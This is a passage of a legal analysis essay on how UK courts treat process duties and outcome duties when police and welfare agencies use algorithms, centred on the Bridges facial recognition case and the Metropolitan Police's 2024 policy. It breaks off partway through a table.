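# Process duties and outcome duties in court challenges to public sector algorithms, and what they imply for frontier AI safety law

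## Process duties, outcome duties and the systems they govern

Police forces, immigration offices and benefit agencies use software to help choose whom to stop, whose application to examine closely and whose payments to investigate. Lawyers and campaigners call these systems public sector algorithms, and since the late 2010s they have challenged a number of them in court. The claims come from several countries and concern very different software, but far more of them are about how the public body decided to use the software than about what it did to people. Most concern whether officials considered discrimination beforehand, wrote down the risks or published rules.

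This affects how much a court victory changes. A police force that loses because it never wrote a proper assessment can fix the breach by writing one, and may then keep using the cameras as before. Legislators have since placed safety obligations on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and many of those obligations also concern documents and procedures. The record of the older systems is therefore some guide to what the newer laws can achieve.

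### How the systems work

Face matching software estimates whether two photographs show the same person. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal described live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Officers compile the watchlist, and the software turns each face on it into a set of numbers. The software does the same with the faces it finds in footage from a street camera, then compares them with the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score is above a chosen match threshold, the software reports a possible match, and an officer compares the two images by eye. If the officer agrees with the software, colleagues nearby may speak to the person, and search or arrest them where they have the power. Retrospective facial recognition starts from a stored image of a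 suspect, often from CCTV or a phone, and searches a database of photographs. The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, and an operator checks them before anything goes to the investigating officers.

Application sorting is for offices that receive more applications than their staff can read closely. The software assigns each application, such as a visa application, to a stream. It may use rules that officials wrote, based on nationality or purpose of travel for example, or a statistical model fitted to past decisions. The stream determines how much time officials spend on the application and how suspiciously they read it. An official decides whether to grant or refuse it, but already knows its stream when opening the file and may have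 to justify a decision that goes against it.

Risk scoring ranks people by their apparent likelihood of committing fraud, making an error or doing something else an agency wants to catch. In a typical welfare scheme, developers use files from past investigations to find characteristics associated with fraud, such as changes in income, household size or length of claim, and build a model that scores each current claimant. Investigators then ask the highest scorers for documents or visit their homes, and some schemes stop payments in the meantime. The agency learns little about the people it did not investigate. If its staff disproportionately targeted one neighbourhood in the past, the old files will contain more fraud cases from there, and the model will tend to send investigators back.

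### Thresholds and error rates

Any such system flags some people it should have left alone and misses some it should have flagged. In face matching, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the list that still return a match. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people on the list that return the right match. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the system flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted ones. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but the Court of Appeal noted that most systems let the user change it to any value.

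Error rates are easy to misread because they depend on the denominator. POST reports that in 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were wrong, or about one in 200. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, or roughly one in 330,000, which divides the wrong alerts by the number of faces scanned. That number must have been over three million. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the first rate, while someone wondering about the risk of walking past the van needs the second. Neither rate shows whether the software does worse with Black passers-by than with white ones, because that would require knowing how many people from each group passed the camera.

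### What a court checks

Judicial review is a court's check on whether a public body acted lawfully. In England and Wales, a claim normally goes to the Administrative Court, part of the High Court, according to LexisNexis' *Judicial review principles*. It may concern a decision, an action or a failure to act. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* says that a claim challenges how a body decided, "rather than the rights and wrongs of the conclusion reached". A body that loses may therefore follow the proper procedure and lawfully make the same decision again. Even a successful claimant may not get an order, because remedies are at the court's discretion, according to the Law Society's Gazette in *What is judicial review and what is it for?* (2026).

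The reason for this restraint is constitutional. Parliament gave the decision to the police force or the ministry, and a judge who remade it would be taking over their job. Judges may read the evidence to see whether the body misunderstood its powers or ignored something relevant, but they may not form what a Legal Action Group text calls their "own preferred view of the evidence". In *Bridges* the Court of Appeal added that process also matters because good processes tend to produce better informed and so better decisions, and because they make public authorities accountable whatever they decide. The first of these reasons is a causal claim, and cases about algorithms are a good place to test it. Once a force has improved its process, one can check whether its software treats people any better.

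Judicial review covers the substance of decisions as well as procedure. Judges strike down decisions that no reasonable body could have made, and decisions that breach a human right or a statutory ban on discrimination. A claimant can challenge results in the Administrative Court if they can rely on a duty about results. Much of the emphasis on process therefore comes from the duties that legislators chose to write.

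### Two questions to put to any duty

A body meets a process duty by taking certain steps, whatever the result. It breaches an outcome duty if a certain result occurs, whatever steps it took. A reasonable-steps duty falls between the two. It requires the body to do what it reasonably can towards a result, and the body breaches it by failing to take a reasonable step that was available. Statutes seldom use these labels, so a duty has to be classified by what would breach it. If a body can take every required step and still be in breach, it is under an outcome duty. If it can comply in full while the harm continues, it is under a process duty or a reasonable-steps duty.

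A process duty governs how a public body makes a decision, not the result it reaches. The standard British example is the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to, among other things, the need to eliminate discrimination. Due regard means serious, informed consideration, after which the body may give more weight to something else. In the 2008 case *R (Baker)*, the Court of Appeal held that an earlier version of the duty "is not a duty to achieve a result". The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's summary of the case says that nearly every equality duty case since has quoted this passage with approval. The claimants were Irish Travellers whom a planning inspector had refused permission to keep their caravans on protected land. The inspector had met the duty by considering their needs, even though the inspector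 gave more weight to protecting the land.

A House of Lords committee complained in 2016 that the wording of the public sector equality duty left authorities free "to consider all the evidence, but still to pursue plainly discriminatory policies", as Local Government Lawyer reported in *Public sector equality duty must be beefed up, say peers*. The committee wanted a new subsection obliging authorities to "take all proportionate steps" towards the duty's aims; Legal Action Group printed the proposed text in *The Equality Act what next*. This would have turned a process duty into something close to a reasonable-steps duty. The government refused. According to a speaker in a 2022 Lords debate (*Equality Act 2010*, Parallel Parliament, 2022), ministers did not want to open the whole Act to amendment, and feared lawsuits over which steps an authority should have taken. That fear was well founded,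 because a reasonable-steps duty lets claimants argue about missed steps.

British law already contains such a duty, the employer's duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff. In the Court of Appeal's *Griffiths v The Secretary of State for Work & Pensions* (2015), for example, a woman who had received a formal warning after 66 days' absence, 62 of them because of her disability, argued that her employer should have applied its attendance policy to her differently. The answers to the two questions are less clear here. An employer that has taken every reasonable step is not in breach, even if some disadvantage remains. But the employer does not have the final say on which steps were reasonable, and paperwork does not count as a step. The Employment Appeal Tribunal, in *The Royal Bank of Scotland v. Ashton* (2010), faulted a lower tribunal for focusing on the bank's reasoning instead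 of the practical result. It relied on earlier rulings that an employer who complies by accident has complied, that one who consults the employee but omits a reasonable step has not, and that an assessment "of itself" achieves nothing. The judges were applying a 1995 Act and warned against assuming too readily that their principles carried over to later law, but tribunals have continued to cite the test.

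Under an outcome duty, unlike a process duty, a public body can take every proper step and still be in breach, and it cannot comply until the forbidden result ends.

Civil lawyers have drawn a similar distinction for a century. The French jurist René Demogue proposed separating obligations of means from obligations of result in 1925, according to Osterling Parodi and Castillo Freyre, who reject the classification in *El tema fundamental de las obligaciones de medios y de resultados*. A doctor must treat the patient with proper care but does not promise a cure, whereas a carrier must deliver the parcel. An obligation of means is closer to a reasonable-steps duty than to a process duty, because a doctor who carefully considers the right treatment but then withholds it has breached the obligation. The International Court of Justice (2025), in its advisory opinion on climate change, warned that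 the line between obligations of conduct and of result can blur, and that neither type is inherently more onerous. A duty to test software may stop a project altogether if the software's maker will not allow access to it, while a ban on a very rare result may burden nobody.

### One benefit score, six duties

Suppose a benefit agency uses a score to flag claimants for investigation. Group A has 10,000 honest claimants and group B has 40,000. The score wrongly flags 8% of the honest claimants in group A and 2% in group B, which is 800 people in each group. An official who counts the wrongly flagged files will find equal numbers and may well see no problem, though an honest claimant in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. Every flag stops the claimant's payments for six weeks while an investigator reads the file. What the agency has done wrong depends on which duty applies.

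A duty to consider is the least demanding. The agency breaches it if it starts the scheme without seriously considering how it might affect the two groups. If officials consider those effects, record the risk in an equality impact assessment (a document setting out the likely effects on different groups and the public body's response to them) and decide that the savings justify the risk, they have complied, even though 800 people in group A still lose six weeks' money.

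A duty to find out goes further, because the agency cannot use ignorance as a defence. The agency breaches it by never measuring wrongful flags by group, or by accepting the supplier's assurances without checking them. Once it has the figures of 8% and 2%, it has met the duty. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal treated finding out as part of due regard, and required only reasonable enquiries. One might call it a duty to take reasonable steps to get information, which for the claimants is still a process duty.

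A duty to have clear rules requires the law or the agency to set out in advance whose data the score may use, who may see it, and what may follow from a flag. Human rights lawyers call this "quality of law": rules that permit an interference with a right must be accessible, have foreseeable effects and protect against arbitrary use. An agency that leaves all this to each investigator's discretion breaches the duty even if the score never errs. An agency can also publish careful rules, follow them exactly and still flag 8%.

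The duty to be open to checking requires the agency to let claimants, courts or auditors see enough of the score to test it. An agency that refuses to disclose how the score works breaches this duty, even if the score is accurate. Disclosure alone doesn't help a flagged claimant, but it may give a lawyer the 8% and 2% figures as evidence for a claim under a stricter duty. The duty's effect on the score is therefore hard to predict from its wording.

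Under a duty to take reasonable steps, the dispute is about the score itself. Suppose one item in the model, the claimant's postcode, causes most of the gap, and removing it would bring 8% down to 3% with little drawback. The agency is in breach if it leaves the postcode in, however thorough its assessment. If it removes the postcode and no other reasonable step would help, the remaining 3% is lawful. Such cases are likely to depend on questions like whether switching off the score entirely is a reasonable step.

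The last kind of duty is a duty not to cause the result. If the law forbids the agency to flag honest claimants in one group more often than in another, then flagging 8% in group A and 2% in group B is a breach, even if the agency had good intentions, tested the system and published the rules. The effect of such a duty depends heavily on how the legislator defines the result. An agency could meet this rule by flagging 8% of both groups, which would leave group A as badly off as before and wrongly stop payments to 2,400 more people in group B. Real bans also usually allow defences. In Britain, a practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is lawful if the body can show that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

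### Five places to look for change

After a ruling, change may show up at five levels. The first is the documents, such as a new assessment or a longer privacy notice. The second is the rules of use, such as who may go on a watchlist or how long an agency may stop payments. The third is the settings or the model, which change when staff raise a threshold, remove the postcode as an input or buy other software. The fourth is the extent of use, meaning how many people the agency scores or how often the police van goes out. The fifth is the measured results for people in each group, meaning wrongful flags, stops and lost payments.

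A change at one level does not always change the others. Suppose the agency raises its threshold, and wrongful flags fall from 8% to 3% in group A and from 2% to 0.75% in group B. That spares 1,000 people, but honest claimants in group A are still four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Or suppose the agency halves the rate for group A to 4% but scores three times as many people. Wrongful flags in the group then rise from 800 to 1,200. Settings can matter a great deal in real systems too. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023) covers the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the live face matching software of two British police forces. It reports that differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant at some settings, though this protects passers-by only if officers use those settings.

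Compliance on paper means that a public body changes its documents but its software still treats people as it did before. This can be hard to recognise from outside, because public bodies publish their assessments far more readily than their error rates. Where nobody has measured the errors, there are no rates to compare.

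## The duty to consider and find out: the South Wales Police facial recognition case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, says that police cameras scanned his face twice. The first time was on 21 December 2017 on Queen Street, a busy shopping street, where South Wales Police had parked a van with live facial recognition. Officers ran the cameras from 8 am to 4 pm with three watchlists, the longest holding 536 suspects. The software reported ten possible matches, of which eight were correct, and officers made two arrests. The second time was at a defence exhibition in March 2018, where the software reported one match, which was correct. The force was testing the technology with a view to national use, and by the end of 2018 it had scanned perhaps 500,000 faces at about 50 events. Bridges sued with the support of Liberty, a campaign group, and the two sides cooperated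 because both wanted early guidance from a court.

Bridges relied on privacy and data protection as well as equality, but the equality ground most directly tests a duty to consider. He argued that the force had never had due regard to the risk that its software would misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often than white men. The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, when the trial began. The assessment raised no concerns, and the force did not write another. At the appeal, his barrister, Dan Squires, put little weight on the flaws in that document and argued instead that the duty was a continuing one and that the force was still in breach.

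Bridges argued that the force should have checked whether the software was biased, but nobody alleged that it was. The Equality Act also bans discrimination, but Bridges made no claim under that ban. He would have needed evidence that the software put some group at a disadvantage, and neither he nor the force had any.

### The loss in 2019

Bridges lost on every ground in the High Court's *Bridges v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2019). In the full judgment, *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, the two judges found "an air of unreality" about the equality claim. They reasoned that the force had no particular cause to suspect bias when the trial of the software began, and that there was still no firm evidence of bias two years later. Bridges's expert, the Michigan State University computer scientist Anil Jain, had written that a force would struggle to confirm whether the software was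 biased if it did not know what photographs the maker had trained it on. The judges answered that the opposite was also true.

They were also reassured that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, and that another officer had gone through the alerts and found no sign of bias. Because this was a trial, they thought it enough that the force kept its results under review.

This reasoning would be fairly ordinary under a ban on discrimination, where the claimant has to show some disadvantage before the defendant has a case to answer. But under a duty to consider, it gives a public body an odd incentive to avoid learning about its software, because the less it knows, the safer it is from legal challenge.

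### What the Court of Appeal took from *Bracking*

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed the appeal on the equality ground and on two others, which concerned officers' discretion over the cameras and the data protection impact assessment. In Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), Thomas Yarrow, a barrister who had acted for the Home Secretary, called the result a narrow victory for Bridges. But every point he counted for the police was about privacy, and they lost on equality.

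The appeal judges noted that the High Court had not cited a single earlier case on the equality duty. They turned to *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a Court of Appeal ruling of 2013 that collected the principles from earlier cases, and stressed six of them:

1. A public body must fulfil the duty before and while it considers a policy.
2. It must do so in substance, with rigour and an open mind. Ticking boxes is not enough.
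3. It cannot delegate the duty to anyone else.
4. The duty continues after the policy begins.
5. If the body lacks relevant information it must get it, which will often mean consulting the people affected.
6. If the body has considered the matter rigorously and understands the likely effect on equality, it decides for itself how much weight equality deserves.

The last principle limits the rest, as Stuart Bracking and his fellow claimants discovered. They were severely disabled people who received money from the Independent Living Fund, typically £450 to £500 a week, to pay for personal assistants who enabled them to live at home, work or study. In 2012 a minister decided to close the fund. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision because the papers before the minister understated what closure might do to the people who relied on it.

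A new minister then considered the closure afresh. Officials gave him extracts from recipients' consultation responses and told him that most recipients would probably face some cut or change in their funding. He asked whether a pilot scheme could produce better evidence and concluded that it could not. In March 2014 he decided to close the fund anyway, and the claimants returned to court and lost. In *R (Aspinall) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2014), Mrs Justice Andrews held in the High Court that he had understood the consequences and that it was not for her to say whether he was right. The closure affected about 18,000 people and took effect at the end of June 2015, three months later than first planned.

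The parties in *Bridges* agreed that the equality duty is one "of process and not outcome". The Court of Appeal said process matters because it leads to better decisions, provides accountability, and reassures people of any race or sex that officials have taken their interests into account. *Aspinall* fits awkwardly with the first reason, because the second minister was much better informed than the first and reached the same decision.

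The judges also traced the duty to a 1999 public inquiry into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, which had found institutional racism. Before then, a public authority was liable only if somebody could show that it had discriminated. Parliament wanted authorities to examine their own practices without waiting for a victim to prove a case, including practices that seem neutral but fall harder on one group. Software that treats races differently, though no one designed it to, is a good example of such a practice.

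### Why the force lost without any evidence of bias

The Court of Appeal accepted that there was no evidence of bias in the South Wales software, but thought that the High Court was wrong to treat this as a defence. The duty is meant to stop an authority from inadvertently overlooking something it ought to know. If the absence of evidence were a defence, an authority could comply by never checking for bias.

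South Wales Police had not tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The software, NeoFace Watch, came from a subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC, and the force did not know what faces NEC had trained it on. Paul Roberts, a NEC manager, gave evidence that the training set held roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release its exact make-up, scale or sources because he said they were commercially sensitive. Jain replied that nobody could tell from this description whether the software was biased. The judges observed that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only to answer the lawsuit, and they found it insufficient. They said NEC's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but the force had its own duty and could not pass it to a supplier.

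The force could have checked the software for bias without NEC's training data. That data would have been only indirect evidence, because software trained on a balanced set of faces can still make more errors for some groups than for others. The force needed the error rates, and it could have measured them by running the software on photographs of volunteers whose identity, race and sex it knew. The Court of Appeal left this option open when it criticised the force for never having checked "either directly or by way of independent verification".

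Megan Goulding, Liberty's solicitor in the case, writes in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2021) that an authority must investigate bias even when the manufacturer refuses to help, and cannot rely on broad assurances. This puts the burden of investigation on the buyer, although the seller holds most of the information. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised that arrangement more generally in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), saying that developers are far too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often worse placed to spot the risks. The ruling gives a police force a reason to demand test results before it signs a contract, but a single force may not be able to make a multinational company hand them over.

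The Court of Appeal also rejected the idea that a trial deserves more leeway, saying that an authority has, if anything, more reason to gather information before or during a trial. The chief constable, Matt Jukes, told the Law Gazette that the force was pleased the court had acknowledged there was no evidence of bias. He added that the force had commissioned academic analysis of the question in 2019, two years after it first used the cameras.

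### Why an officer's check was no answer

The High Court had called the officer who reviews each match an important failsafe, but the Court of Appeal gave three reasons for discounting this check. The duty concerns how an authority informs itself, so a safeguard that operates later, on the street, does not discharge it. People also make mistakes when comparing faces, which is why judges in criminal trials must warn juries about identification evidence. Finally, the check did not address Bridges's complaint that the force had no information about bias.

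The first reason is strictly legal and would not apply to other kinds of duty. The officer's check would matter a great deal if the question were how many innocent people the police had stopped. On Queen Street, two of the ten alerts were wrong, and the judgment records no intervention in one of them, which suggests the check caught one mistake and missed the other.

Even if officers reject most wrong matches, the relative gap between groups can stay the same. Suppose equal numbers of men and women walk past a camera, and the software wrongly flags 10 men and 40 women. If officers reject nine in ten of these matches, they approach one innocent man and four innocent women. The check spares 45 people, but an innocent woman is still four times as likely as an innocent man to be approached. The gap grows if officers also find some groups' faces harder to tell apart.

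### What 290 alerts could not show

The force's best evidence was a review by Dominic Edgell, a police constable, of its 290 alerts from mid-2017 to June 2018. Of these, 82 were true and 208 false. The share of false alerts was 66% for men (124 of 188) and 82% for women (84 of 102). Edgell put the difference down largely to two women on the watchlists whose faces had such generic features, known in the trade as "lambs", that the software kept matching other people to them. He classed the people in 98% of the true alerts and 98.5% of the false ones as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias.

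82% of the alerts for women and 66% of those for men were false, but these figures don't show whether the software was better or worse with women. The share of false alerts also depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras. If no wanted woman had come near them all year, every alert for a woman would have been false, however good the software was. Wanted lists tend to contain more men, so one would expect a larger share of the alerts for men to be true.

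As with the Metropolitan Police's alerts, a fair comparison requires the number of innocent men and women who walked past the cameras, which nobody counted. This table combines Edgell's false alert counts, 124 for men and 84 for women, with invented crowd sizes.

| Innocent passers-by (invented) | Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104,000 men, 104,000 women | 1 in 839 | 1 in 1,238 | Men about 1.5 times as often |
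| 124,000 men, 84,000 women | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | No difference |
| 155,000 men, 52,500 women | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 625 | Women twice as often |

All of these crowds are plausible. A force that sends its van to shopping streets will scan a crowd something like the first, and one that sends it to football matches will scan a crowd something like the last. The same 290 alerts could therefore come from software that performs worse for men, worse for women, or equally well for both.

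The ethnicity figures are weaker still. If 98.5% of the 208 false alerts were for white people, only about three were for anyone else, and one more or one fewer would change the rate for all other groups together by a third. The "lambs" do not settle whether the software is less accurate for women. Two faces may have produced the excess of false alerts by chance, but "lambs" on the watchlist are also one result to expect if the software is poor at telling women apart.

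The Court of Appeal identified the main flaw, which was that checking for bias required knowing the race and sex of everyone the cameras had scanned. The force could not know this because it deleted the data on unmatched faces almost at once. The High Court had counted that deletion in the force's favour, as a privacy safeguard, when it decided that the cameras were a justified interference with private life. But the deletion also left the force without the totals it needed to calculate error rates for each group. Privacy law favoured deleting data that would have helped the force meet its equality duty, and a force cannot be blamed for complying with privacy law.

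But the judges did not accept that this ended the inquiry. The software might still have a built-in bias "which needs to be tested", and a test with volunteers does not require keeping images of strangers' faces. The force also kept the ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days, so someone could perhaps have counted the men and women in a sample of it, though the court did not discuss this in its reasons on equality. Classifying passers-by by race from the footage would have been much more dubious.

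### How far the duty to find out goes

The duty to consider discrimination would mean little if an authority could meet it without knowing the relevant facts, so the courts have added a duty to inquire. In *Bridges*, this required South Wales Police to take reasonable steps to obtain information but not to make the results fairer, and the Court of Appeal added that the duty does not require the impossible. If the force had tested the software, found that it wrongly flagged Black women twice as often as white men, and kept using it after serious thought, Bridges would probably have had to sue under the ban on discrimination, with the force's test as his evidence.

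Public bodies have a duty to inquire even where equality is not at stake. This duty comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with schools open to all, but a newly elected council reversed the decision. The Education Secretary thought there was too little time to select pupils, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to keep to the original plan. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister failed this test because he had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

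This general duty is easy to satisfy. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, which is known as the *Wednesbury* standard. Claimants have still won under this standard in planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax cases, according to *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*.

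The equality duty is stricter. In *Aspinall* the government argued that a minister who reasonably believes he has enough information has complied. Mrs Justice Andrews rejected this, saying that the court must decide whether the minister was in fact properly informed. The 2024 ruling in *DXK* went further. The Home Office kept no figures on how quickly it housed pregnant women and new mothers seeking asylum, so it could not compare them with anyone else. The judge found a breach of the equality duty and ordered the Home Secretary to collect the data. *When Are Public Bodies Legally Required to Proactively Collect Data?* (Somers-Joce and Tomlinson, 2025) points out that the judge said the equality duty could justify stepping in over missing evidence where the *Tameside* test alone might not.

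*Aspinall* looks lenient beside *DXK*, because the court allowed the minister to close a fund without knowing how many people would have to leave their homes. The cases seem to differ in how much a number would have added. The minister in *Aspinall* already assumed that most recipients would suffer, and nobody could suggest a reliable way to work out the number. The Home Office in *DXK*, like South Wales Police, did not know whether there was a problem at all.

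More recent rulings have gone the other way. In *R (RR) v The London Borough of Enfield* (2025), a man challenged a council's scheme for allocating social housing. The lower court found a breach because the council did not monitor its allocation statistics, but the Court of Appeal held that the duty applies when an authority exercises a particular function and does not create a separate obligation to monitor, as Solicitors Journal's *RR v London Borough of Enfield* explains. In 2026 the government also defeated a claim that it had to keep statistics on the housing of LGBT+ asylum seekers, according to 1 Crown Office Row's *David Manknell KC and Edward Waldegrave in successful defence of Equality Act* (2026), a note from the chambers whose barristers defended the case.

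After these cases, a police force's duty to find out about bias before using the software is fairly firm, but any duty to keep measuring it is rather less so. That matters because the software changes: Roberts told the court that NEC usually releases a new version of its algorithm every year, and a test of last year's version may reveal little about this year's. The duty is a continuing one, so a force that installs a new version without asking what has changed ought to be vulnerable to challenge, though it could cite *Enfield* in reply.

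The general duty to inquire may become more important as officials rely on AI for advice. Since February 2026 British data protection law has given people extra rights over significant decisions made solely by automated means, including the right to contest them and to have a person intervene. Those rights do not apply when an official is meaningfully involved, even if the official follows the software's recommendation. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that *Tameside* can fill this gap. If an AI system materially influenced a decision, the official would have to make reasonable inquiries about the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and would have to inquire further the more they relied on the system. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is demanding enough for this and suggests closer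 review where AI threatens important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is enough, because information about a system can be so central that it would be irrational to decide without it.

*Bridges* gives some support to Craig. South Wales Police had a written assessment, and an officer reviewed every match. Two High Court judges thought this was enough, so it would have been difficult for an appeal court to hold that no reasonable police force could have thought the same. Bridges won because the equality duty set a stricter test. Someone harmed by software that is equally unreliable for everybody could not rely on that duty. Huq's argument works better for cases where the software largely determines the decision, such as when a caseworker approves recommendations all day and rarely checks the basis for them.

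### Can judges assess software?

Judges have no particular skill in statistics or machine learning, and judicial review gives them little chance to learn, since they normally decide on written evidence without hearing the experts questioned. Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to Combat the Code*, lists as an open question in this field how far courts must defer when they evaluate AI models' predictions. There is a good case for deference, because a judge who misreads an error rate may stop a useful system or approve a harmful one, and because Parliament gave the decision to someone else.

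The Court of Appeal agreed with part of this. It said that choosing between Roberts and Jain was not its role and would be inappropriate in judicial review. But it did not need to choose. Judges can decide whether South Wales Police ever tried to find out if NeoFace Watch was biased by looking at what its officers did, without settling the technical question of whether it was biased. This reply is convincing where an authority has done nothing.

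The duty is less help when an authority has investigated, but badly. Imagine a police force that tests its software on 200 volunteers, eight of them Black, at a higher match threshold than officers use on the street, and reports no significant difference between groups. The force has checked for bias, and its report will look respectable. To find a breach, a judge would have to assess the test itself and accept that eight people are too few and that the threshold matters. *Aspinall* supports arguments both for and against doing so, because the court decides whether the information was adequate but must not "micro-manage" how officials gather it.

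Lawyers are already making claims of this kind. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that there has been no adequate assessment of how far the Home Office's tools discriminate. If such a case reaches court and the Home Office produces an assessment, the two sides will argue about whether it was adequate, and the judge will probably need an expert to explain what a good test would have involved.

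## The duty to have clear rules: from South Wales in 2020 to London in 2026

South Wales Police also lost the *Bridges* appeal because its officers could put almost anyone on a watchlist and use the cameras almost anywhere. This breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. In 2026 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, successfully defended its use of the same technology in court with a long, detailed policy.

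### What Article 8 requires of rules

A public authority may interfere with private life only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as preventing crime. Judges consider these conditions in order, so if the interference was not in accordance with the law, good reasons cannot justify it.

By the time of the appeal, Bridges accepted that the police had the power to use the cameras. But acting in accordance with the law also requires the rules for using a power to have the "quality of law". They must be public, their effects must be foreseeable, and they must not give officials so much discretion that everything depends on who exercises it. The rules can be in a force's own published policy rather than an Act of Parliament, and they need not answer every question in advance. The more intrusive the power, the more precise they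 must be.

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), the judgment on the London policy, Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey illustrated the requirement with two stop and search powers. The first, under the Terrorism Act 2000, let an officer search people on a hunch, and in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that this breached Article 8. The second let police search people for weapons, and the UK Supreme Court upheld it in 2015. The police needed a reasonable belief, supported by evidence, that searches were necessary, and they had to limit the searches to a defined area and period and tell each person the reason. Both powers let officers search people they had no reason to suspect, so the courts' different conclusions came from the rules on how the powers were used.

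The duty to have clear rules is a process duty, but judges apply it more strictly than the duty of due regard, which leaves the final weighing to the public body. Judges decide for themselves whether the rules are clear enough, which the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* described as a yes or no question. As with the equality duty, the court made no allowance for the technology still being on trial.

### What South Wales Police left open

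The force relied on data protection law, a government code of practice on surveillance cameras, and its own documents. In substance, the data protection rules required only that the force have a proper policing purpose and need the cameras to achieve it. The code did not cover who could go on a watchlist or where a force could use the cameras, so the outcome depended on the force's own documents.

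In one document, South Wales Police said its watchlists could include suspects, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought the last category could cover anyone who interested the police. Another document omitted that category, so it was unclear who was eligible. The operating procedure covered the length of a watchlist and the quality of its photographs, but not who belonged on it. On location, the force could point only to a statement that it had used the cameras at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas, which did not limit where it could use them in future.

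The judges declined to write better rules themselves. They suggested that once a police force had settled who could be on a watchlist, the choice of location might follow, because it would often depend on whether the police had reason to expect those people there.

The data protection impact assessment failed as a result. The law required the force to assess the risks to people's rights and explain how it would deal with them. Bridges and the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, had many complaints about the assessment. The judges thought some of them were unfair, because the force had discussed Article 8 and had said openly that it intended to scan as many faces as possible. But the force had assumed that its use of the cameras complied with Article 8, and the gaps in its rules made that assumption wrong. It could therefore have fixed the assessment largely by fixing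 the rules. The court did not decide whether the assessment should have covered racial and gender bias, because that complaint fell outside the ground of appeal.

### A small effect on many people

Bridges also argued that the scans were disproportionate, meaning that their harm to privacy outweighed their benefit. The Court of Appeal had already found a breach of Article 8, so it did not need to decide this, but it did and rejected his argument. His barrister said that the High Court had counted only the effect on Bridges and ignored everyone else who walked past. The Court of Appeal replied that the claim was about two occasions on which the police had scanned Bridges. It added that the effect on each other passer-by was as negligible as the effect on him, and that it "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

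This reasoning has some merit, because if trivial intrusions added up, ordinary CCTV in a busy city might become unlawful just because many people walk past it. But the court's comparison is uneven, since it weighs the whole community's interest in catching offenders against the effect of a brief scan on one man. The reasoning also covers only people the software does not flag. In London, from January to early September 2024, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The risk to one person on a single trip is small, but at that rate a force that scans a million faces can expect about 30 false alerts, and being stopped by the police is not a negligible intrusion. The judges did not have to consider such stops because officers never stopped Bridges.

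The judges did accept that where a claimant challenges a general measure, such as a policy, it may be right to weigh its effect on everybody. Earlier that year, a Dutch court had struck down the legal basis of a welfare risk scoring system because it failed to strike a fair balance.

### The stop near London Bridge

Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols areas affected by youth violence. On 23 February 2024 he passed police cameras near London Bridge, and the software matched him with his brother. The brother was on the watchlist because a court wanted him for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had inflicted grievous bodily harm on Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man, but questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

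Thompson sued that May with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who had seen the stop. Carlo says she has stayed away from the Notting Hill Carnival and from a protest at the King's Coronation because of the cameras. In June the force asked the claimants to pause the case while it reviewed its policy, accepting that parts of it were unclear and could make it look more permissive than intended. The force published a new policy on 11 September 2024. In December the two sides settled the original claim, and the force agreed to pay Thompson. The claimants went on to challenge the new policy, so no court has ruled on the one that applied when officers stopped Thompson.

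It is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced the new policy. The force had decided on a review ten weeks before the claim, but only three weeks after the stop.

### The policy of September 2024

Officers may use live facial recognition openly in London for three purposes, and each has its own limits.

| Permitted use | Where the cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots | Small areas with high or fast-rising crime, or where missing people are likely to be, and access routes within about 300 metres | For crime: suspects in the area's main types of offence, suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, some supervised offenders. For missing people: everyone the force is trying to find |
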